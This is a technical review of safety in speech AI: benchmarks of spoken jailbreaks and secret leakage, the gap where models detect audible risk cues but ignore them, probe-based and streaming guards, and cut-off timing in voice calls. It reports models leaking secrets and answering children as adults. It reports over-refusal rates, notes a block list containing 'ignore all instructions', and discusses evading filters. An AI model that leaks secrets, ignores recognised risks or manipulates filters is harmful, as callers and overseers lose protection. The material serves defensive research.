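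| Model | Refuses harmful requests: text | Refuses harmful requests: clean speech | Leaks secrets: text | Leaks secrets: clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 19.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 66.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 55.1 | 62.2 |

Refusals of openly harmful requests carry over well from text to speech, and the Gemini models even refuse more often in speech. But Gemini-3-Pro leaks about four times as many secrets in speech as in text when given the same requests. The standard is strict, since a user who reads out a card number and asks for it back in groups of four may have done nothing wrong. However, that strictness can't explain why the model treats the same request so differently in speech and text.

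Whether speech or text draws more toxic responses varies by model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic responses to audio than to text, while Qwen2 did the opposite.

A model can recognise a risk and still fail to act on it, even when the risk is in the words. Gemini-3-Flash correctly flagged 98% of the spoken English items containing secrets when asked to judge them, but leaked 89% of such secrets when asked to handle them. It flagged 78% of written English jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) as unsafe, but refused only 17%. A developer who tested only whether such a model recognises risks would greatly overestimate how well it guards against them.

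### The speech grounding gap

In the second tier of VoxSafeBench, the reason for caution is in the audio rather than the words. A child asks how to use a power drill, a person with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home, or an adult asks about gory films while a child talks in the background. A text model and a human reviewer checked that every transcript was harmless by itself. The tested model's system prompt includes a reminder that the speaker, delivery and background may matter, but doesn't specify which one does.

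The language model DeepSeek-V3 then labels the responses. A response counts as safe only if it mentions the cue and either declines or answers with a warning. To find out why models fail, Wang and colleagues also asked each model directly about the cue, for example whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. In a separate test, they gave some models the cue in writing. The results below, in percent, are for Gemini-3-Pro and the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers.

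| Cue | Model | Identifies the cue when asked | Safe response, cue only audible | Safe response, cue written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Child speaking | Qwen3-Omni | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Slurred speech | Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Slurred speech | Qwen3-Omni | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Child in background | Gemini-3-Pro | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
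| Child in background | Qwen3-Omni | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Angry voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| Angry voice | Qwen3-Omni | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |

Wang and colleagues call this pattern the speech grounding gap, meaning that a model can identify a cue and responds well when it is written down, but does not act on it when it is only audible. Gemini-3-Pro identified a child's voice in 83.1% of clips but responded safely in 39.5%, so in at least 43.6% of clips it could identify the child but did not respond safely. The gap was larger for GPT-4o-Audio with slurred speech, which it identified 92.8% of the time but responded to safely 2.7% of the time. It also answered every one of the children's requests as if an adult had asked.

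For anger, by contrast, stating the speaker's emotion in text raised Gemini-3-Pro's score by only 15.7 points, to 32.0%, whereas the best of three text models given the same information reached 88.8%. Most of the shortfall remains even when the model doesn't have to detect anger from the audio, so Gemini-3-Pro apparently hasn't learned that it should calm an angry person who asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife. Gemini-3-Pro does respond to some audible cues, though. When other people were talking nearby and the user raised a sensitive subject, it warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o-Audio.

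The identification scores may overstate how well the models recognize voices. Kimi-Audio scored 1.3% when asked whether a child or an adult was speaking, far below the 50% expected from guessing on an even mix. That suggests nearly all the clips had the same correct answer. If so, a model inclined to answer "child" could score well even if it was bad at telling the voices apart. The safety scores may be too low, because a cautious answer that never mentions the cue gets no credit. Neither problem accounts for the jump in scores when the cue is written, because the model and the scoring method are the same.

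Synthetic speech is probably not the explanation either. Wang and colleagues replaced it with human recordings for three of the safety cues and the privacy test with bystanders, and average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. They did not do this for children's voices or slurred speech.

Deciding how a model should use vocal cues is harder. VoxSafeBench rewards a model for treating slurred speech as a sign of impairment, but another of its tasks rewards refusing to guess a speaker's health from a recording. These goals can conflict, because a caller may be slurring from a stroke. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of requests to infer personal details from a voice, far more than any other model, and was among the worst at acting on vocal cues. Training it not to profile speakers may have contributed to both results. To close the grounding gap without creating new false alarms, a model would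 have to use a cue for one purpose and ignore it for another.

### AEGIS: turning detected risk into refusal

If a model's activations contain evidence of a risk that its answer ignores, a developer can try to make the answer take that evidence into account. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026), which is unrelated to the text dataset AEGIS2.0, does this for jailbreaks. The test attacks disguised harmful requests through wording, language, several speakers or changes to the sound.

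Liao and colleagues first examined six audio models without added defences. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to separate harmless requests from successful attacks. They also estimated the probability, based on each layer, that the model would open with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". In Qwen2-Audio, the probes became more accurate in the middle and later layers, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern, which Liao and colleagues call the risk-to-refusal gap.

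AEGIS leaves the original network unchanged and adds two small parts to it. The first is a gate at a middle layer, chosen separately for each model. It converts the activations at the end of the user's request, h_m, into a risk score between 0 and 1:

g = σ(f(h_m))

Here f is a small neural network and σ squeezes its output into that range. The second part is a set of adapters, small trained matrices A and B in the later layers. If g is above a threshold, they adjust the activations h in each of those layers:

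h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

With a threshold of 0.5, an ordinary question that scores 0.03 leaves the adapters off, so the model answers as usual. A disguised request that scores 0.95 turns them on at nearly full strength. AEGIS then increases α until the output meets a preset test for refusal.

On new examples of attacks that AEGIS had trained on, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, averaged over the six models and three collections of attacks. When Liao and colleagues left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, the average was 2.6%. That is still a large improvement, but some individual results were weaker. Voxtral Small, for instance, still gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of the attacks in one collection left out of training, down from 22.8%.

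The gate also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, refusals rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, from about 17% to 23%. The paper describes this increase as marginal, but refusals more than tripled for Voxtral Small, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The rate should be lower for ordinary callers, who ask fewer questions that look dangerous. However, the XSTest recordings and the spoken harmless requests used in training were both synthetic, so it is unknown how the gate behaves with a noisy line or an unusual voice.

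Liao and colleagues also used Qwen2-Audio to test the design with parts removed and to compare alternatives. The middle columns show the percentage of unsafe answers on each collection of attacks. AEGIS and its variants were not trained on the collection used to test them.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
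| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Adapters without the gate | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 58.7 |
| Adapters in every layer | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 58.9 |
| Speech recogniser as a first step | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | 38.2 |

The adapters can stop nearly all the attacks without the gate, but the model then refuses more than half of the harmless requests. The gate mainly serves to reduce these refusals. The speech recogniser stopped almost all the attacks that used several speakers but nearly doubled the success of the JALMBench attacks, so turning speech into text does not protect against all types of attack.

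The risk-to-refusal gap is weaker evidence that a model recognizes risk than its name suggests. In Foo and Lee's experiment, a direction in the layer 8 activations of Qwen2.5-Omni separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but deleting it barely changed the refusal score. A probe can find information that the model does not use, or does not use as a sign of danger. AEGIS's gate may also be partly detecting the difference between attack recordings and plain synthetic speech, though its success on unfamiliar attacks makes it less likely that this is all it detects. Liao and colleagues did not test the gate against attackers who know about it and design their attacks to evade it.

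AEGIS also has not addressed the problem shown in VoxSafeBench. It was trained on harmful requests, so there is no reason to expect its gate to open when a child asks about a drill. A developer could train a similar gate on vocal cues, but would first have to decide which cues justify a refusal.

### Tests that score only text

In the AEGIS study, a text classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the outputs of all six models. Most of them answer only in text, though VITA-1.5 can also speak. Foo and Lee measured the first written token and, in a smaller test, the written answer. Roh and colleagues also scored text. Several of the models in VoxSafeBench can speak, but its judge considered only their words.

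*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a full-duplex model in which a language model writes text and a separate decoder turns it into speech, so a text score is a reasonable guide to the words the user will hear. A text score is less informative for a model like Moshi, which predicts text and sound together. In both cases, the score does not cover the tone of the reply or whether harmful words come out before the refusal. AEGIS also takes its reading at the end of the request, a point that exists in a turn-based system but not in a full-duplex one.

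### Internal detectors compared with external filters

An internal detector needs the model's activations, so it suits companies that run their own models and developers who use open ones. The pharmacy couldn't attach one to GPT-Live. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built for text exchanges with Claude. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

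The main advantage of internal detectors is speed, because they add very little work to activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small external classifier would need about 8 billion. *AERIC* (2026), another text-only study, measured the slowdown directly. Its probe made generation 2.34% slower, which would be hard to notice in conversation, while an external guard that checked each new piece of text made it 79.40% slower.

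The AERIC probe was only modestly accurate, however. On a difficult set of dialogues, it ranked a random unsafe reply above a random safe one 71% of the time, against 68% for the external guard and 50% for guessing. Other text probes have done much better. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks for probes less than 0.2% the size of the model they monitor.

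Probes are harder to update than external filters, because a probe fits the activations of one model, while an external filter can stay in place when the developer changes the speech model. The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies one fixed policy to one model, and the paper lists as future work a probe that users could redirect with a written instruction. AudioGuard's rules, by comparison, can change without retraining. Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs did not work reliably on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. Voice calls produce long inputs quickly. At Moshi's 12.5 steps a second, a ten-minute call is 7,500 steps.

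An internal detector also uses the model's own interpretation of the request, so it shares the model's mistakes. This avoids errors from a separate transcript, which might garble "sleeping tablets" when the model has interpreted the words correctly. But if the speech encoder has discarded the flat voice, a probe on the later layers can't recover it, whereas a waveform filter with its own encoder might. A probe isn't redundant alongside an external classifier, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores had less in common with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores had with each other. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations, so the kind of training that weakened refusals in Roh and colleagues' experiment could also disrupt a probe fitted beforehand, while an external filter would work as before.

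## When a filter acts: checking speech as it is spoken

An internal detector can score every token as the model produces it, but like any other filter, it protects a caller only if the system acts on its output in time. A developer can hold the audio until a filter approves it, play it while the filter runs and cut it off if the filter flags it as unsafe, or play everything and review it afterwards.

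Holding written replies until they have been checked is a common default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a guardrails library for text that shows the user nothing until every check has finished, unless the developer changes that setting. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service also scans each chunk of text before sending it, which adds some delay but improves accuracy.

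ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* recommends that text agents hold each reply until it has been checked, but that voice agents check replies during playback. The company, which sells a platform for building such agents, estimates that holding a reply typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Checking during playback adds no delay, but if a reply fails the check, some of its audio plays before the call ends, often less than 500 milliseconds.

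Any delay from a filter adds to a response that is already slow. *SPEARBench* (2026), which measures how natural speech-to-speech models sound in conversation, found that the models' average delay between the end of a question and the start of the answer ranged from 959 to 2,724 milliseconds, compared with 742 milliseconds for the people in its recordings. With a 500-millisecond check, even the fastest of these models would take about twice as long as a person.

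Holding a complete reply can take even longer, because the filter has to wait for the last word of the text. Uniphore's *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, a vendor's account of how it protects cascades, puts this wait at one to three seconds.

| Design | Added delay | Unsafe speech heard if the filter works |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the audio until it passes | 200–500 ms (ElevenLabs); 1–3 s for a complete reply (Uniphore) | None |
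| Check during playback, then cut off | None | Often under 500 ms (ElevenLabs) |
| Review afterwards | None | All of it |

These figures are suppliers' estimates, and neither company explains how it measured them.

The choice also limits what the system can do after an unsafe verdict. On ElevenLabs' platform, if a held reply fails the check, the caller never hears it, and the agent can try again up to three times with corrective instructions. If the audio is already playing, the only option is to end the call. ElevenLabs suggests that healthcare businesses block dosage recommendations. If the pharmacy did this with checks during playback and the assistant began to name a dose, the system would hang up on a caller who may be at risk of an overdose.

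### Checking the request before the model answers

An input filter can act before the model says anything unsafe, but the default order of events in OpenAI's Realtime API does not guarantee that a filter that reads transcripts will act in time. When voice activity detection finds that the caller has stopped talking, the server adds the audio to the conversation as a user message. The speech-to-speech model then starts its response while a separate speech recogniser starts transcribing the audio. OpenAI's API reference, *Realtime*, states that the transcript can arrive before or after the response. The filter may therefore receive the request when the caller is already listening to the answer.

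The transcript can also be wrong when the model's interpretation is right. OpenAI describes the transcript as only "a rough guide" to that interpretation. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser produced "I had otoo accident", but the model responded correctly to the caller's auto accident.

OpenAI's remedy is to have the speech-to-speech model transcribe the turn as well, through a second request that leaves the conversation unchanged. In its examples, this cost three to five times as much as ordinary transcription when the request included only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much with the whole session. The transcriber is also now a model that follows instructions, so a caller who can manipulate the assistant might be able to manipulate the transcript that a safety filter would rely on.

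A developer has to switch off automatic responses for the check to run before the model responds. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* recommends switching off automatic interruptions as well.

LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* shows how a proxy, a server that relays traffic between an application and OpenAI, can apply this pattern to every call. The proxy switches off automatic responses when a session opens and passes the caller's audio on unchanged. Once OpenAI returns the finished transcript, the proxy runs its filter on it. If the transcript passes, the proxy requests a response. If it fails, the proxy cancels any response in progress and has the model speak a warning.

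LiteLLM's sample configuration blocks any turn containing "system update" or "ignore all instructions" to guard against prompt injection. A caller to a computer helpdesk could easily say "system update" innocently. The sample warning also includes the phrase that triggered the block, which would help an attacker find a wording that passes.

Only LiteLLM's own content filter currently supports this mode. If a developer selects another company's filter, the proxy logs an error and starts without it, leaving the voice sessions unprotected.

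Checking the input before the model starts its answer adds the time for transcription and filtering to every turn. Uniphore avoids most of this delay in its cascades by starting the input filter and the text model together. The model can plan and write while the filter runs, but the system doesn't speak the answer or carry out a tool call until the filter has finished. Uniphore aims for the filter to finish within about 50 milliseconds. It says small classifiers can do this, while models with eight billion or more parameters take 600 milliseconds or longer.

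A developer could use the same arrangement with a speech-to-speech model by letting it generate a reply during the check and holding back the audio. But the 50-millisecond target would not apply. In a cascade, the transcript already exists when the filter starts, whereas with OpenAI's speech-to-speech models, transcription starts only when the turn ends, so the filter has to wait for the transcript.

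Uniphore also advises developers to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, because a false alarm only leads to a clarifying message. That is reasonable if the assistant just asks the caller to rephrase, but much less so if the filter ends the call, as ElevenLabs' manipulation filter can. In the earlier example with 50 unsafe requests among 10,000, more than four in five alarms were false.

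All these arrangements depend on a pause between the request and the reply, which a full-duplex model may not leave.

### How much the caller hears before a cut-off

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building assistants, checks replies during playback. According to OpenAI's *Guide*, the Python version supports only output guardrails for live voice agents, so developers have to build any input check separately. By default, the toolkit runs the developer's check after every 100 characters of the reply's transcript and again when the transcript is complete. A failed check can interrupt the reply.

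This can work because the transcript usually runs ahead of playback. OpenAI's servers produce audio faster than real time, and the user's device stores the surplus until it is due to play. OpenAI says the check "often" cuts off unsafe output before the user hears it.

Suppose the check runs every k characters, the voice speaks s characters per second, and the model generates text g times faster than the voice speaks it. The first k characters are ready after k/(gs) seconds. If the check and the command to stop playback take another L seconds, and the application delays playback by d seconds, the caller listens for k/(gs) + L − d seconds before the cut-off. Multiplying by s gives the number of characters heard:

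characters heard = max(0, k/g + s(L − d))

The first row of the table uses OpenAI's default interval of 100 characters. The other values are assumptions, including a speaking rate of 15 characters per second throughout.

| Case | k | g | L (s) | d (s) | Characters heard | Seconds heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default interval | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 33 | 2.2 |
| Check every 500 characters | 500 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 133 | 8.8 |
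| Text no faster than speech | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 108 | 7.2 |
| Slower check | 100 | 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 46 | 3.1 |
| Playback delayed by one second | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Playback delayed by 2.2 seconds | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, if the pharmacy's assistant began a reply with "Most adults can take a few more than the label says", the caller would hear "Most adults can take a few more" and then silence. The slower check takes 1.4 seconds, the time AudioGuard needed for a clip. ElevenLabs' half-second of audio is about eight characters at this speaking rate, so a system could achieve it only with a fast check and text generated far ahead of the voice.

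The formula assumes that the reply is unsafe from its first word and that the first check catches it. If the unsafe words come later, a system that generates text faster than speech does much better. With the default values, the second check covers 200 characters and finishes when the caller has heard about 58, so if the unsafe words start at character 110, the caller hears none of them. If text is no faster than speech, the caller has heard about 208 characters by then, including 98 from the unsafe part. The risk therefore continues throughout the reply when text is slow, but when text is fast it is concentrated in the first few seconds, and a short delay before playback removes much of it.

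How far the text runs ahead of the voice varies a lot between systems. *Ottilie* (2026) describes a virtual host for live shopping broadcasts, in which captions ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice until the developers delayed them. A transcript filter in that system would have had plenty of time to check the text before it was spoken. Moshi generates speech in step with the conversation and predicts its text only slightly before the audio, so its g is close to 1.

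Developers can also set the Agents SDK to run a single check on the complete transcript. This check can still interrupt the reply if the text is finished well before the speech. A 600-character reply takes 40 seconds to speak. With g at 4 and the same half-second check, the caller would hear about 158 characters, or 10.5 seconds, before the cut-off. With g at 1, the caller would hear the entire reply.

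More frequent checks reduce what the caller hears before a correct cut-off but make a false alarm more likely. At the 2% false alarm rate used earlier, again assuming independent errors, six checks on a harmless 600-character reply have an 11% chance of interrupting it. Checking every 25 characters would take 24 checks and raise that chance to 38%, while reducing the speech heard before a correct cut-off only from 33 characters to about 14.

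The calculation also assumes that the sound really stops. The two main ways to connect to the Realtime API are WebRTC and WebSocket. With WebRTC, interrupting a response clears the stored audio automatically. With a WebSocket, the application must stop playback itself. If it only cancels the response, the caller can go on hearing audio that has already reached the device. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *PACE* that some services may also send more output after a cancellation, so their system discards everything that arrives from a cancelled response until the next one begins.

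### Safeguards that check every token

Checking every 100 characters is a compromise for filters that assess whole passages. Researchers have also built guards that update their classification after every token or sentence. All the results below come from written text or, in one case, text and images, so they show how quickly a guard can recognise unsafe words but not how well it works in a call.

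Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a separate language model with small classifiers attached to its last layer. It judges each new token in the context of the prompt and the reply so far. The hard part of training such a guard is deciding where an unsafe reply becomes unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) cut each unsafe reply off after each token in turn and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe content if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token already unsafe.

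In use, the guard flags a reply only after it scores two tokens in a row as unsafe, so a single stray score can't stop the reply. Its F1 was about two points lower than that of the version that waits for the complete text. In a timing test on 813 replies, the guard raised its first flag in the same sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one for nearly 86% of the replies.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead. For a prompt x and the reply up to token t, the training target is the average harm score of M possible continuations:

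v̂ₜ = (1/M) × Σ harm(x, reply up to t + continuation m)

Kavumba and colleagues used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If a judge scored 14 of them as fully harmful and two as harmless, the target would be 0.875. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions, but most of their likely continuations do, so the forecast is high. In speech, a warning that comes a few words early could be enough to stop the voice in time.

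On the same 813 replies, the largest StreamGuard raised its first flag on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time in 89.9%, late in 2.2% and never raised a flag in 7.9%. "On time" is a generous measure for speech because it includes any flag up to the end of the unsafe sentence, and a caller might have heard much of the sentence by then. In 91% of the replies, the unsafe sentence was the first one, when the text has had the least time to get ahead of the audio.

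A guard that flags a reply early can be forecasting well or overreacting to a reply that happens to turn unsafe. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark the unsafe tokens in 300 replies and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to fire before the first one. They attribute this to overreacting to keywords. The timing alone doesn't prove it, because they chose replies with clear unsafe passages, where stopping early does no harm. A better test is how often a guard stops safe replies. On safe replies that resemble unsafe ones, StreamGuard's false alarm rate was 4.5%, almost the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.6%, so its earlier warnings did not bring more false alarms on these replies.

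NExT-Guard needs no token-level labels. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into more interpretable features, to a guard that normally classifies complete replies. Fang and colleagues select the features, typically 32, whose activations differ most between safe and unsafe text. At each token, the system adds up these activations, weighted by how well each feature separates safe from unsafe text, and stops the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

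NExT-Guard's average F1 on replies was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best rival streaming guard, but the whole lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% against the rival's 63.7%. The two were almost equal on Aegis2.0, and NExT-Guard was more than three points behind on BeaverTails. Building a streaming guard this way takes few resources, but these results do not show that NExT-Guard is generally more accurate.

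Kelp is an internal detector that keeps a small running memory of evidence of risk. It added 0.42 milliseconds of delay per token in tests by Li, Wu and colleagues (*Kelp*, 2025). Stopping replies at the first flagged token reduced the share of harmful replies from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a standard helpfulness score fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a detector loses when any single token can stop the reply. This table gives F1, in percent, on replies to prompts from the WildGuard dataset.

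| Detector | One verdict at the end | Any token can stop the reply |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small text classifier | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| ShieldHead, an earlier internal detector | 58.5 | 33.1 |
| Kelp without training for consistency | 84.3 | 50.9 |
| Kelp | 84.6 | 83.3 |

The versions in the last two rows have the same architecture and almost the same score on complete replies. Li and colleagues trained only the full version to treat the start of a reply as safe, change its verdict rarely, and not go back to "safe" after finding harm. A developer who compared the two only on complete replies would see no reason to prefer the full version.

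*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with guards built for complete replies. On the paper's own benchmark, WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4% on complete replies, but when it ran after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe replies at some point. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8% on complete replies and flagged 59% of the safe ones when run after every sentence. The benchmark includes the model's written reasoning, which may raise alarms that a spoken answer would not. Still, a developer who connects an ordinary text guard to the Agents SDK's periodic checks should measure how often any check during a safe reply raises a false alarm, as well as how often the check on the finished text does.

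SentGuard waits for a complete sentence and releases it only if the text so far passes. While it checks one sentence, the model writes the next, so Yu and colleagues expect no extra waiting after the first approved sentence. Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On one of the five, it wrongly flagged 15.2% of safe replies.

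### What changes when the text is spoken

A developer could connect any of the separate text guards to a speech-to-speech model's output transcript. Kelp would instead need access to the model's activations. Li and colleagues tested Kelp on Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio, but they used only the model's text and image abilities.

A guard can't recognise harm before the text reveals it, which limits the benefit of checking every token. If a token is about four characters long and the guard needs only two tokens, k falls from 100 to 8, and with a very fast check the caller might hear only two or three characters. But if the guard needs most of a 75-character sentence, the effective value of k is still about 75, and with g at 4 the caller hears at least 19 characters. Forecasting could reduce this, although Kavumba and colleagues measured their guard's timing only to the nearest sentence.

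SentGuard's method would prevent the caller from hearing any unchecked sentence, but the delay depends on how fast the model generates text. At four times the speed of speech, a 75-character opening sentence takes 1.25 seconds to generate, so with a half-second check the caller waits 1.75 seconds. If text is generated no faster than speech, the caller waits 5.5 seconds. In both cases, the system can check each later sentence while the previous one plays, so the only extra silence is at the start.

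Text on a screen is also easier to retract than speech. If a filter flags a paragraph late, the application can replace it with a refusal, possibly before the user has read it. A caller hears words in order, at a fixed pace, and an abrupt stop in the middle of a word draws attention to what came before it.

Even an instant text guard can miss harm that is only audible. Ottilie's host read viewers' messages aloud, and on its first night several accounts sent messages that looked meaningless in writing but were profane when spoken. Its output filter checks everything the audience might hear, including viewers' names and the prepared lines that replace a failed reply. This is a sensible rule for other voice systems too, since a developer can easily forget to check a fallback message. However, the system needs a waveform filter to catch sounds that the text doesn't reveal. This filter can also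 benefit when the model generates audio faster than it is played, but it has to wait for the sound to be generated.

### What stays in the conversation after a cut-off

Stopping the sound doesn't remove the reply from the model's context. Because the model generates speech faster than the device plays it, the context may contain several sentences that the caller never heard. If the caller says "go on", the model could continue from the end of the unsafe answer, even though the filter stopped playback near the beginning.

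Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured a harmless version of this problem. Their benchmark has 108 cases in which a user interrupts a spoken list and asks the assistant to repeat the current item, say more about it or move to the next one. The assistant used the right item in 25.0% of cases when the system only cancelled the response, and in 96.3% with PACE.

PACE tracks how much audio the user's browser has played. After an interruption, it discards the unplayed audio and sends the model up to five seconds of what the user heard, followed by a recorded explanation and the user's new request. The 96.3% figure may be slightly too high, because the judge couldn't always tell which item should have come next. But this doesn't explain most of the improvement, and repeating or expanding an item is easier to judge. All the interruptions came from users, so the test didn't measure how often a model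 returns to an answer that a safety filter has stopped.

OpenAI's Realtime API has its own repair, called truncation. The application reports how much audio the device has played, and the server keeps that part and removes the rest. The server also deletes its text transcript of the reply, so that the context contains no text the user hasn't heard. The Agents SDK truncates automatically when a user talks over the assistant on a WebSocket connection.

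Truncation helps the model but makes the call harder to review. An interrupted reply has no final transcript, so if a filter interrupts a reply, the record may lack the text that explains why. To investigate false alarms or run a filter over the entire session later, a developer has to save the transcript fragments as they arrive.

An application can also delete the whole reply from the history. When ElevenLabs' platform retries a held reply, it deletes that reply and gives the model instructions for the next attempt. This is safe because the caller has heard nothing. If the caller has already heard "Most adults can take a few more", deleting the reply would leave the model unable to correct those words. The application would need to tell the model what it had said and why that was wrong. It couldn't replace the deleted reply with a corrected recording, because the Realtime API doesn't let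 applications add spoken assistant messages to the history.

A blocked request can remain in the context too. LiteLLM says that the model never processes an instruction its proxy has blocked, but OpenAI's server has already added the caller's audio to the conversation by the time a transcript exists. LiteLLM describes cancelling the response and speaking a warning when it blocks a request, but does not mention deleting that audio. Unless the application deletes it, the model may still use it on a later turn.

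The most serious mismatch involves actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a user who hears "I can book 10am" and says "OK" after the assistant has generated a change to 2pm. In the pharmacy call, the caller might agree to a small refill while the model's context contains a larger one that the caller never heard. PACE's design therefore requires the system to delay an irreversible action until the device has played the proposal behind it. The tested version can't yet do this automatically, because it tracks how many seconds of audio the device has played but not which words they contained.

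## Full-duplex conversation, which has no turn boundary to check at

Moving an assistant from OpenAI's turn-based models to GPT-Live removes the simplest place for an input filter. With the turn-based models, the application can wait for the filter to finish before it requests a response. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove these response requests, because GPT-Live controls when it speaks. GPT-Live also sends no event when a spoken response ends, so the application can only estimate when to run an output filter that needs the complete answer.

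OpenAI offers turn detection in GPT-Live-1 so that developers can keep building around turns. But the model doesn't wait for a detected boundary before speaking, so it may already be talking when the filter receives the signal that the caller has finished.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own safeguards. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of its safety infrastructure still work on separate user and assistant messages, so a server has to infer these from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server finalises a message only when one speaker has held the floor for long enough. A filter that waits for final messages gets reliable text late, while one that uses provisional messages may check words that the server corrects a moment later, or attribute the assistant's words to the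 caller.

Full-duplex models don't necessarily answer too early. OpenAI reports that Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did. Turn-based systems can also answer half a request, but the developer can make them wait while a filter checks that half.

### Requests that have no label yet

Suppose a caller says "Can you tell me how many of these sleeping tablets" and pauses. The sentence might end with "I can take on a long flight" or with "would knock out my flatmate". A filter that has received only the opening must treat both requests the same way, so it will either block the harmless one or allow the harmful one. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the caller hasn't yet said the words that distinguish the two requests.

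Forecasting doesn't remove the problem either. The guard built by Kavumba and colleagues estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a written reply are. For this opening, the best possible forecast from the same method would be the share of such callers who go on to ask for something harmful. If one in 500 does, the forecast is 0.002, and a threshold low enough to stop that caller also stops the other 499.

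*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for written replies, identifies two errors that arise only when a filter judges unfinished text. The filter can flag the opening of a reply that would have stayed safe, or flag an unsafe reply only after the user has seen the unsafe part. The paper also warns that a guard can learn to score well from the prompt alone, because almost all the harmful replies in typical datasets are harmful from the start. In a full-duplex call, the prompt may be incomplete when the reply begins, so a guard that had learned this shortcut would lose the evidence it depends on.

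### LateIntent-Bench

*When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how full-duplex models behave when the words that reveal a request's intent come late. Its benchmark, LateIntent-Bench, has 98 pairs of requests based on an existing collection of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair share an opening, such as "Could you help me draft a news piece about", but one turns out to be benign and the other harmful. An automatic filter checked that each opening was ambiguous and that an assistant should help with only the benign request.

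Xiao and colleagues used a synthesiser to read each complete request in a single fixed voice, then inserted 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds of silence into the recording at the end of the opening. The words stay the same, so only the timing of the revealing part changes. Two requests per pair and four pause lengths make 784 sessions per model, or 3,136 for the four models tested: Moshi, PersonaPlex (which lets developers set the assistant's voice and role), FLM-Audio and NVIDIA's VoiceChat-11B.

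If the opening ends at time t_end and the pause lasts δ seconds, the revealing words begin at t_reveal = t_end + δ. The **premature response rate** is the share of sessions in which the model starts speaking before then:

premature response rate = Pr(t_onset < t_reveal)

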